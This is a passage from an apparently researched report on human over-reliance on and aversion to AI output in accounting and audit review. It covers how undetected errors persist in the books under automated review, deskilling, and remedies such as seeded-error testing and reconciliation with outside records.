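| Law and Shen | Statement audit, 648 offices | Before against after the first AI hire; use in each audit unknown | Serious restatements about 35% lower; no clear change overall | The same link, with lasting differences between offices removed |

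## When reviewers accept wrong AI output or reject correct findings

In the detection-rate formula, D = a·c + (1 − a)·u, the reviewer determines c, the share of flagged errors they uphold, and u, the share of unflagged errors they find. Trusting the AI too much mainly lowers u, and trusting it too little lowers c.

### Two ways to trust an AI too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a flag, without enough checking. In the lift company's case, the software might not flag the invoice that the accountant wrongly booked as $120,000 of revenue for this year. A reviewer who takes the missing flag as evidence that the invoice is fine doesn't read the contract and so leaves the error in place, which lowers u.

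The software might instead flag a contract that the accountant recorded correctly, and suggest a wrong amount. A reviewer who accepts the change creates a misstatement. D excludes these new errors because it counts only errors that were there at the start. In the invented ledger, the AI raised 198 false flags, so a reviewer who acted on 5% of them would add about 10 errors to the books while removing 72.

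In most of the over-reliance experiments described here, the AI supplies a draft, a figure or a score, and people have to find what is wrong with it. The AI doesn't flag any of its errors, so a is zero and the detection rate is u.

People can check too little without being biased. In Lijo's model, a worker rationally stops checking when another minute of it is not worth the time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who bears the effort of checking while the institution judges the outcome. Such a worker may check less than the institution wants even if they judge the AI accurately. A warning might therefore help someone who overestimates the AI, but not someone who knows the risk and has no reason to spend the time.

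### An AI tool or an AI employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's work. The researchers, from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources (HR), 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on its charts. In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and HR managers reviewed job descriptions.

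All managers in a field saw the same documents, but the researchers described the documents' origin in three ways. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee.

Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference. Managers who saw the AI tool label found 41% of the errors, and the rate for the other labels was within one percentage point of this. About 30% of what managers marked as wrong was correct. The managers reviewed budgets and job descriptions, but their detection rate was similar to that of auditors who review working papers.

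The label did matter to managers whose companies list AI agents on their charts. In this table, the rows for the two employee labels add the estimated effect of the label to the average for the AI tool label:

| Manager's company | Label on the drafts | Seeded errors found | Asked for a second review that could cost them money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists AI agents on its charts | AI tool | 37% | 50% |
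| Lists AI agents on its charts | AI employee | 30% | 72% |
| Lists AI agents on its charts | Human employee | 42% | 36% |
| Does not | AI tool | 42% | 45% |
| Does not | AI employee | 44% | 42% |
| Does not | Human employee | 41% | 48% |

The drop from 37% to 30% means managers found about a fifth fewer errors. The paper's abstract puts the decline in error catching at 16%, but that figure is for a score that also accounts for false alarms. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors and doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

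This subgroup was small, with only about 60 managers seeing each label if 23% of those in the experiment also came from companies with AI agents on their charts. The trial's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, does not mention a comparison by organisation chart, although the full analysis plan is not public. However, Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' own AI use could explain the result, and none produced the same pattern.

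The managers in this subgroup may not have trusted the AI employee more than the tool, since they asked for a second review much more often. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, in the trade magazine HRD, quotes Wiles describing their attitude as "it's already not my job". That attitude would also lower u, but for a different reason than automation bias.

Second reviews might make up for the errors managers miss. Suppose a second reviewer finds 37% of the errors the first one missed. When the AI is labelled an employee, managers find 30% of the errors, and second reviews in 72% of cases raise the total to about 49%. When it is labelled a tool, managers find 37%, and second reviews in half of the cases raise the total to about the same level. The company would then find about as many errors with either label, but pay for more reviews with the employee label. It would find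 fewer errors if the second reviewer also treated the draft as someone else's responsibility. Wiles recommends making a named person responsible for each agent's work, but the experiment did not test this.

### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to reading the notes of an annual report. They recruited 2,784 people online and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Next to each table was a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and based the errors on the kinds that language models had made in earlier work.

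How well people did depended heavily on the type of error:

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of people who noticed |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as two that had changed places | 82% |
| A real figure from the table, but for another year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

More than two-thirds of participants missed the errors that required applying the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. These errors resemble conceptual errors in accounts, and language models also have difficulty applying some accounting rules.

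Participants made the opposite mistake on one table. The AI's figure for BlackBerry's emissions was correct, but to see this, participants had to know that there are two ways to measure emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted the figure. A general bias for or against AI can't easily explain why the same people accepted wrong figures and rejected a correct one when they lacked the necessary knowledge.

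Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it measures u but can't show whether the suggestions lowered it.

Beck and colleagues also varied the task. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This led them to reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no worse, and by one measure it was slightly better (68% against 66%). For an auditor, the result is still worse if missed errors do more harm than false alarms. A firm might similarly discourage staff from disagreeing with the software if it makes them write a long explanation each time.

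A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, so its lack of effect is weak evidence against paying auditors for the errors they find. In the experiment by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, rewards did make auditors more sceptical, as long as false alarms were rare.

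Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance, though fewer than half of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes a week earlier. Among those who had, people who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so training people to be sceptical might not have the same effect.

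### Teachers and AI grades

A trial with teachers suggests that people may defer to an AI only when it is strict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was either too harsh or too generous. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could find the fair mark by counting.

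When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark with the human label and 1.59 points away with the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues' headline figure of 22% comes from a regression in which the difference was 0.30 points. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

Teachers deferred to the harsh AI mark even though they generally rated the AI less favourably than a colleague. Those who deferred most were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. If reviewers of accounts reacted the same way, they might be more likely to act on a false flag than to accept a false assurance that an entry is correct. The trial did not test this, and marking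 one exercise is very different from reviewing a ledger.

### Why polished output is hard to review

A human preparer often leaves signs of where they had trouble. A junior auditor who didn't understand a lift contract might leave a cross-reference blank, write a vague conclusion or put a question in the margin. A senior who has time to check only part of the file can start there. A language model may describe a contract it has misread in the same confident prose as one it has read correctly. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that reviewers find it harder to tell which parts need scrutiny because all the output looks excellent.

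Suppose that junior auditors prepare 100 working papers, 10 of which contain an error, and that a senior has time to check 20 papers and recognises every error in them. If 20 of the papers look untidy and contain 8 of the errors, checking those leaves 2 errors in the file. If an AI prepares the papers with the same number of errors but they all look equally good, the senior has to pick 20 at random, which finds 2 errors on average and leaves 8. The AI would have to make only 2.5 errors per 100 papers to leave 2, so it can make fewer errors than the juniors and still leave more in the reviewed file.

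Farrell's article is an opinion piece, but one of Beck and colleagues' results is consistent with its argument. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones, so the wrong figures do not seem to have made people slow down. However, these were single numbers, and the experiment did not compare polished drafts with untidy ones.

An AI's explanation of its answer can also be fluent but contain claims that the documents don't support. Vicente and Matute (2026) review research on explanations in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and find mixed results. In some studies, explanations made people rely on the AI more. They also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

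### Remedies for over-reliance

Warnings are probably the simplest remedy. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for an invented disease, helped by a simulated AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. Among the 175 students in the first experiment, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors also made people less likely to carry the AI's bias into later decisions made without AI.

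In the third experiment, people who had AI help made more errors than people who worked without it, despite the protection that the warning gave. People could do the task well unaided, so a flawed AI was of little help. An AI might still help with harder work, such as comparing 10,000 invoices with their contracts. Unlike the trial with teachers, these experiments found no significant difference between false positives and false negatives.

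Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot influence their first estimate. An auditor would read the lift contract, write down $30,000 and only then open the AI's calculation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) cites research on this approach from outside accounting but does not assume that it works the same way for accountants. The paper points out that an auditor's own first mistake can become an anchor too. An auditor who wrote down $120,000 might dismiss the AI's correct figure.

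Judging first is also slow, and a firm that did it for every entry would lose most of the time that AI-led review saves. It makes more sense for a few difficult judgements or for a random sample of entries that the AI did not flag.

Reviewers need to check the AI's answer against its source, but Beck and colleagues' participants missed many errors even with the source table on the same screen. Nearly a quarter accepted a figure from the wrong year or category. A link to the right page helps a reviewer who knows what to look for, but is less useful to one who doesn't know the accounting rule. It can't help with an unrecorded sale, because there is no AI answer to check.

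Confidence scores could in principle guide reviewers to the doubtful items, but reviewers do not always use them well. In Choi and Xie's bookkeeping study, accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even when its confidence was low. Researchers interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy found the opposite problem among fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, which suggests that they gave its score too little weight. A score is also useful only if it is accurate. Huang, Xiao and Wang warn that the probability a language model assigns to its words is not the probability that its accounting conclusion is correct.

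### When auditors discount sound AI evidence

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount sound advice because it comes from a machine, can do as much harm as over-reliance. In the invented ledger, the AI flags 80 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer upholds 90% of these flags, AI-led review finds 72 errors. If the reviewer upholds only 60%, it finds 48, fewer than the 60 a person finds alone.

The best-known evidence on this comes from auditors. Commerford and colleagues (2022) studied how auditors treat evidence that contradicts a company's complex estimates. They found that auditors rely less on such evidence when it comes from an AI system than when the same evidence comes from a human specialist, according to Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*

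Auditors can also partly discount evidence. Suppose a company has recorded $3.5 million for future warranty claims, and an AI system correctly calculates that the lowest reasonable figure is $4 million. An auditor who gives this evidence only half its proper weight might ask for a correction of $250,000 instead of $500,000, which would leave half of the detected misstatement uncorrected.

Later experiments suggest that some of this aversion comes from auditors protecting their view of their own competence. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026, *Contemporary Accounting Research*) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors. The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skill and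 others about their weakest.

Next, they assessed the discount rate that a company's management had used to value future cash flows. A lower rate makes future money worth more today. For example, $1 million due in ten years is worth about $558,000 at a rate of 6% but $463,000 at 8%. Management's rate was aggressively low, and a valuation specialist correctly pointed this out in every version of the case. The versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

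Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist less competent, even though the qualifications and conclusion were the same. As a result, they were more willing to accept management's aggressive figure. Their distrust of AI made them less sceptical of the client, even though distrusting AI may feel like scepticism.

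In these experiments the advice came from a human specialist who used AI, so auditors might react differently to a flag that comes directly from software.

### Remedies for aversion

Writing about their strongest skill stopped the auditors from discounting the AI-based advice. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, explains that the second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did. The researchers conclude that firms should combine AI training with recognition of auditors' existing skills. They also suggest calling the training "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that staff lack expertise.

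This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on practising auditors, and it worked. But the specialist's advice was always right, so relying on it more always helped. The experiments don't show whether confident auditors are better at telling good AI advice from bad, or simply accept more of both. A firm could make matters worse by encouraging its auditors to rely on a mediocre AI system.

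Auditors may also rely more on AI when they can provide some of its input. A 2024 experiment by Commerford and colleagues, cited by Huang, Xiao and Wang, tested this and found that the effect depended on how strongly the auditors believed that outside forces control what happens to them. Letting auditors provide input may therefore help some members of an audit team and do little for others.

Familiarity with AI might also reduce aversion to it. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes an experiment by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie on how companies' financial executives respond to AI-based audit evidence. The researchers asked 115 executives to value a patent for a fictitious company and gave them an auditor's estimate. They varied whether the company used AI for its own financial reporting and whether the auditor's estimate came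 from a person or an AI system.

When the company in the scenario used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommended value if the recommendation came from an AI system rather than a person, a difference of about $1.05 million in the patent's value. When the company did not use AI, executives found the two sources almost equally reasonable. So they showed no clear aversion to AI, and they preferred it when the company used AI itself.

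Unlike the auditors, these executives were deciding whether to change their own company's figure after a review, so their acceptance affects whether a company corrects a misstatement, not whether the auditor finds it. The researchers assigned the company's AI use as part of the scenario, so the result doesn't show that executives at real AI-using companies trust AI more. Still, as in the finding about AI employees, people responded differently to AI where it was already an accepted part of the organisation. Whether this improves or worsens decisions may depend on whether the AI is right.

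### Proposals that still need testing

Huang, Xiao and Wang propose a protocol that tries to guard against both kinds of misplaced trust. It first divides an accounting task into small pieces and sorts them by whether someone can check them against fixed criteria or has to weigh competing interpretations. An AI can lead on many pieces of the first kind, with a person checking the result. A person leads on the second kind, and the AI can act as a critic.

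For the lift company, reading the start date in the contract is a piece that someone can check directly. Deciding whether a vague cancellation clause changes when the company has earned its revenue is a judgement. For a judgement, the accountant would follow these steps:

1. Record an independent estimate of this year's revenue before seeing the AI's answer.
2. Read the AI's answer, with a link from each claim to the relevant part of the contract.
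3. Check the evidence and the reasoning, including any assumption that either side has challenged.
4. Write and sign a conclusion that explains which parts of the AI's advice they accepted or rejected.

The last step matters because it makes rejecting the AI's output as visible as accepting it. But it also adds work, and Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that extra work can change people's answers. To avoid favouring either answer, a firm would need to ask reviewers for as much explanation when they accept the output as when they reject it.

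Huang, Xiao and Wang have not yet tested whether accountants make better judgements with the protocol, but they did check whether people could apply its categories consistently. Two coders classified 20 invented cases and agreed on the stage of work in all of them. However, both coders reached a clear answer about the kind of thinking required in only 12. The protocol sends unresolved choices to a person, so it might save less time in practice than the categories suggest.

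They also tested software that searched three banks' annual reports, totalling 1,406 pages, for the sources of 18 figures. The software ranked the right page first for 13 of the figures and in the top three for all 18. This would make source checks faster, but a reviewer still has to find the right cell on the page and confirm that the AI has not mixed up years or categories. The researchers acknowledge that mandatory checks may become a formality, take up scarce time or lead people to reject sound advice.

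Holmstrom and Peters suggest that using AI for one task may make auditors less careful in the next. They expect auditors who hand work to generative AI to feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues, and therefore less motivated. If so, u could fall even in parts of the audit where nobody uses AI. This effect would be separate from any loss of skill over time.

Their proposal describes two experiments. In the first, junior auditors would either complete a task on loan losses themselves or have an AI do it, and then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors would do the same and then complete a different audit task, which the researchers would use to measure the quality of their judgement. Before the different task, some would rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, to test whether this restores any lost motivation. The proposal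 contains no results, so it isn't evidence that AI harms auditors' work on later tasks, but it is a reason to measure that work as well.

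## Why errors can stay in the books longer under automated review

Trusting an AI too much or too little changes what a single review finds. But companies close their books every month, so the November review could still catch an error missed in October. How long an error lasts depends largely on whether later reviews can detect what the first one missed.

### Missing an error once and missing it every time

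The AI-led review in the invented ledger found 72% of the errors. If the company repeats this review every month on everything in its books, and each review has an independent 72% chance of finding each remaining error, then 28% of the errors remain after the first month, 7.8% after the second and 2.2% after the third. If the system instead misses the same errors every month, later reviews find nothing more, and 28% remain after three months or even three years.

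Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If b is the share of errors that the system can never find, and q is its chance of finding each of the others at each review, the share left after n reviews is

b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ⁿ

With b at 10% and q at 80%, the first review again finds 72% of the errors, but 10.7% survive three months. All three systems have found the same share of errors after one month, so readers can't infer much about how long errors last from the detection rate of a single review.

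Repeated attempts at the same task give a rough idea of b. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 160 bookkeeping tasks from the month-end closes of ten invented companies. Each model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt counted as a solution only if it met every criterion, with about 14 criteria per task on average. The most tasks any one model solved at least once was 21.5%, and that model failed the rest in all eight attempts. Together, the nine models solved 42% at least once. Switching models therefore seems to help, though nine models also had nine times as many attempts as one. The blind spot should be smaller in ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers picked tasks on which earlier models had done badly.

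Different models can also make the same mistakes. In the same tests, two models reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole company, and two posted the same wrong cost variance, taken from the same source. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when models wrote ledger entries for crypto-asset transactions. Models from every family chose the wrong account or left out a line, though they rarely got quantities or amounts wrong. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with a shared limitation.

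People have lasting blind spots too, especially when they lean on last year's work, but a newcomer to the team may break the pattern.

### How an error settles into the books

A missed error can become a precedent for later entries, because bookkeeping software often suggests an account for a transaction based on how the company booked similar ones. Suppose the lift company books its first $120,000 contract entirely as revenue and the review misses this. When the customer renews a year later, the software suggests the same treatment, and the renewal may look too normal for an anomaly detector to flag.

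In this case, repeating the error hides it in the second year's income statement. The company should report $90,000 from the first contract and $30,000 from the renewal that year, and it books the same total, $120,000. Revenue is correct only by coincidence, and the balance sheet still lacks a $90,000 liability. A reviewer who compares revenue for the two years sees $120,000 in both and has no reason to ask questions.

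Copying an earlier entry can cause an error even when that entry was right. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the software company Digits found that payments to the same merchant can need different treatment depending on the account used to pay. Software that relies only on the merchant's name would copy the earlier entry anyway.

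Closing balances also carry errors forward, because each month starts from the balances at the end of the last one. If December's closing balance omits the $90,000 liability, so does January's opening balance. Many reviews check only the new month's entries, which may all be correct in January. Each error then has one chance of being caught, so 28% survive even if the AI's misses are completely random and it would have caught most of them on a second look.

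Staff then use this year's incorrect revenue figure to set next year's budget, calculate bonuses and estimate tax. These numbers all agree with the incorrect figure, and a later reviewer may take the agreement as confirmation that it is right.

In an example from Benchek and colleagues, an AI model, Muse-Spark-1.1, checked the costs that an invented law firm had paid for clients and expected to recover. The firm's detailed record and general ledger both showed a balance of zero, but the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. The model found the bills but did not open the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees. It treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting, although the balance was zero partly because of the error. It did catch a $2,950 labelling mistake, so a manager who read its answer could easily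 have thought the check was thorough.

All of this matters less if somebody checks the items the AI did not flag. In AI-led review nobody does, so errors in those items are found only through something like a customer complaint or a tax inspection. Some errors disappear from the balance sheet before anyone finds them. If the lift customer had not renewed, the balance sheet would have become correct again when the contract ended in September, and nobody would have known that two years' profits were wrong.

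### What happened when AI kept a company's books for months

In 2025, the New York research team Penrose Labs created AccountingBench, which tested how errors build up when AI models close a company's books month after month. The models worked with a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and Penrose compared their results with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

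After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. In later months, "all models accumulate compounding errors", according to the researchers quoted in Public Accountant, and overall balances ended up more than 15% away, or about half a million dollars. Twelve monthly errors of 1% in the same direction would add up to only about 12%, so errors were probably larger in later months than in the first. This comparison is rough because the balances differ in size.

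The errors seem to have accumulated for two reasons. The models sometimes recorded transactions before fully interpreting the source data, and then had trouble undoing the mistake. Once the books contained errors, the models' work also became confused and they stopped attempting corrections, which led to more errors. They kept adding entries without resolving earlier differences, whereas an accountant who finds an unexplained difference in March would normally go back to February.

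The test measured bookkeeping rather than review, and it used one company and models that are now well out of date. It also measured how far the model's balances were from the accountant's, not how long each error stayed in the books. It is still useful because each month started from the model's own earlier work, as it would in a real company.

Newer models do much better on individual tasks. In the APEX-Accounting tests, the best model met 56.4% of the criteria in July 2026. *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the leaderboard page of Mercor, the data company behind the tests, now shows a top score of 71.5%, though on 100 tasks instead of 160. No model in the July tests solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts.

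On easier tasks, AI already beats many accountants. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) tested 12 junior accountants with CPA licences on simplified versions of four of Mercor's tasks. They averaged 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 of its attempts, each of which took less than ten minutes. A system that makes fewer errors in the first place leaves fewer to stay in the books, and this may matter more than how the books are reviewed.

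A system that makes no errors in 20 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 15%. Even a system with a 5% chance of getting any one month wrong has only a 54% chance of getting all twelve months of a year right.

Tests on real books are also encouraging. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) had an open-weight model record 59 transactions from one quarter of a small British company's accounts. The value-added tax it calculated was within 7 pence of the figure in the human-prepared return. The company was Kurkiewicz's own, and the model received notes on anything the invoices and bank records could not explain. An expense booked to the wrong account can leave the tax unchanged, so a close match does not mean every entry was right. The post does list some errors.

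All of these newer results cover a single period or a single task. So does the benchmark from the accounting software company DualEntry, which tests the month-end close with 12 separate questions. The results show that models have become much better at handling the first month. Whether they have improved as much at handling the twelfth depends on how well they notice and repair their own earlier mistakes, and a test that begins from a clean starting point can't measure that.

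### AI errors that reached boards and outsiders

A survey from August 2026 suggests that AI errors get past companies' checks. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Workiva, which sponsored the survey, sells software for financial reporting and audit, so it benefits if executives worry about AI errors.

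Workiva's announcement does not give the wording of the question, and news reports differ on what the 26% means. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) describes errors that had reached the board or outsiders, as Workiva does. *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes errors that internal audits caught before they got that far, which would mean the checks were working. Workiva's version is more likely to be right, since Workiva ran the survey, but confirming it would require the original wording of the question.

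Even on Workiva's reading, the survey does not show how long the errors lasted or whether any were in financial statements. If an executive's company has never found an AI error, its AI may be accurate or its internal audit may be weak. There is also no comparable figure for human errors, which have presumably reached many boards.

Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports a higher figure from another survey, in which more than six in ten financial services professionals believed that an AI error had reached clients. The survey covered client work in general, and respondents' beliefs are weaker evidence than an internal audit finding.

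### The case that automated checks find errors sooner

The best counterargument is that automated checks happen far more often. Software can check for a January error the night it is made, while an annual audit can't find it until the year is over, however good the auditors are.

Suppose that a company makes 100 errors on 1 January. The human reviewer in the invented ledger found 60% of errors, and here that reviewer checks the books once a year, with a fresh chance of finding each remaining error. The AI-led review runs monthly. This is the share of errors still in the books:

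| Arrangement | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly AI-led review, fresh chance each time | 28% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Monthly AI-led review, same blind spot each time | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Annual human-only review | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |

Even with a permanent blind spot, the monthly automated review will have caught more errors than annual human-only review until the second annual review. The average time an error lasts favours the automated review even more. Under annual human-only review, that average is 20 months (12/0.6). Under the monthly review with a blind spot, 72% of errors last one month, and the other 28% would have to last nearly six years to bring the average up to 20 months. For errors made in the middle of the year, the first annual review comes six months sooner, and the break-even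 point falls to about four years.

With these numbers, most errors do not last longer under automated review, but those in the blind spot do. Whether automated review is an improvement overall depends on which errors are in the blind spot. Removing typing mistakes within a month is useful, but it may not make up for a misapplied revenue rule that lasts six years.

The table favours the human reviewer by assuming that they read every entry and get a fresh chance to catch errors each year. Real auditors mostly test samples and often repeat last year's tests. The table also favours a company that replaces its annual review with software, because it treats all errors as equally serious. A company can instead keep the annual audit and add the monthly checks. The audit may then find what the software missed, as long as the auditors don't look less carefully because the software has already checked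 the books.

Automation also lets a company recheck old books cheaply. When a better model comes out, the company can run it on the last three years of closed accounts, which would be very expensive to do with human reviewers. This could uncover some errors that had gone unnoticed for years, but only if somebody decides to reopen closed periods.

Some companies want more than monthly checks. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native finance function* describes the goal of a "zero-day close", in which managers always have a current, reconciled view of the company's finances. OpenAI has not yet reached this goal. Current figures would let managers notice a strange number within days, but an error of a kind the system misses would appear in them just as it would in annual figures.

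The times in this comparison come from assumed detection rates. AccountingBench and the newer benchmarks measure accuracy, and Workiva's survey counts companies with errors, so none of them measures how long errors go undetected. Fraud investigators record durations, and in the ACFE survey, frauds found by reconciling accounts had lasted less than half as long as those found by external auditors. That is consistent with the argument for frequent checks, but it doesn't compare AI-led review with human review. A direct test would record when each error entered the books and when someone found it under each kind of review, and would keep undetected errors in the count.

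A company can easily miscalculate the average time to detection by including only the errors it has found. For the system with the permanent blind spot, this would give an average of one month. The system would look twenty times faster than the annual review, but the calculation would leave out 28% of the errors.

### Loss of skill

Keeping people as a backstop works only if they can still find errors. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018), in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, argue that when staff rely on decision software, experienced people can get out of practice and beginners may never develop the skill. Their argument builds on the theory of technology dominance, which Arnold and Sutton proposed in 1998.

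The second way is more worrying for audit firms, because today's juniors are the managers who would have to catch the AI's mistakes in ten years. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Dowling, Leech and Moroney, which found that among auditors with similar experience, those who had worked with highly restrictive audit software were less able to perform audit tasks. In a later case study, new auditors felt that such a system made them more knowledgeable, while experienced reviewers complained that it made them sign off every minor working paper before they could turn to the risky areas.

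This evidence comes from older software that led auditors through fixed steps. Juniors might learn more from a language model that explains its reasoning, or they might learn even less because it does so much of the work. Sutton and colleagues say researchers have a limited understanding of how the loss happens. They also report that adding explanations to earlier systems improved users' learning only modestly, and sometimes not at all.

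The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth.

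These figures are not detection rates in the sense used here, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. The study was also observational, so doctors may have used AI for different patients from those they examined without it, and the two groups may not have been equally likely to have adenomas. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, and the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. In a reviewer of accounts, that habit would do as much damage as a loss of skill whenever the AI missed an error.

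If the annual reviewer's detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, the average error would last about 25 months instead of 20. The kinds of error the AI misses would be affected most, because no other check covers them.

Firms could respond by having staff do part of the work without AI, such as one client's close each quarter. Sutton and colleagues also suggest training with simulations of real cases. They describe a system that took junior insolvency accountants through 12 re-enacted cases. In early tests, the juniors came to understand the process better but were still far from expert.

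### How to stop errors from lasting

Comparing the books with outside records is the oldest remedy. Bank statements, suppliers' statements and customers' confirmations come from people who did not copy the company's mistake, so comparing the books with them can stop an error from carrying over from one closing balance to the next. The law firm's check failed partly because the two records it compared were both internal and contained the same error.

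Even an outside record can only expose errors in what it records. In the lift company's case, the bank statement confirms that the customer paid $120,000, but doesn't show when the company earned it. To find the timing error, somebody has to recalculate the liability from a list of contracts with their start and end dates, without using last month's balance. *Crypto Accounting Bench* suggests that this limit will matter more as AI improves. On the best of three attempts, the models got every asset quantity and 97.8% of the base amounts right. Most of the remaining errors were in the choice of account, which a comparison of totals is unlikely to reveal.

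Sampling unflagged items can find errors of any kind, but slowly. If a reviewer checks a fresh 5% of all unflagged entries each month and recognises 60% of the errors among them, any particular error has a 3% chance of discovery per month and lasts 33 months on average. Sampling finds a mistake much sooner when the software has repeated it. If the lift company has booked 12 contracts the same wrong way, the reviewer has a 31% chance of finding at least one of them in a month, and a 67% chance within three. Because the software treated all 12 the same way, somebody can then find the rest by searching for contracts with that treatment.

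To do that, the company needs to know which later entries followed the wrong one. *Crypto Accounting Bench* recommends that companies keep human review and reconciliation, record where each entry came from, and have a way to reverse it. Without those records, an accountant who corrects the first lift contract may leave the renewals as they are, and the software will then have more wrong examples than right ones.

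Of these remedies, only regular tests with seeded errors measure the blind spot directly. The company can plant the errors in a copy of its ledger to keep them out of the real accounts. If it plants the same errors three months in a row, it can also tell random misses from permanent ones. With a detection rate of 72%, about 2% of the errors should get through all three reviews if the misses are random, and 28% if the review misses the same errors every time.

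The results are more useful when broken down by type of error. A system that finds 72% of seeded errors may find every typing mistake but no wrongly timed revenue, and the breakdown would show the company where it needs human reviewers. The tests also need new errors over time, because staff may adjust the software until it catches the old ones. Tumpati and colleagues have released the generator behind their bookkeeping test, which can produce fresh cases with known correct answers. But someone had to think of its 23 types of inconsistency, and errors that nobody has thought of are the most likely to last. Seeded tests therefore work best alongside random sampling of the real books.

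## Who answers for an error that an AI-led review missed

A kind of error that an automated system misses may be discovered only after it has cost somebody money. The law usually still makes a named person or firm responsible for the accounts, but they may have had little chance of catching the error.

### One misstatement and the people around it

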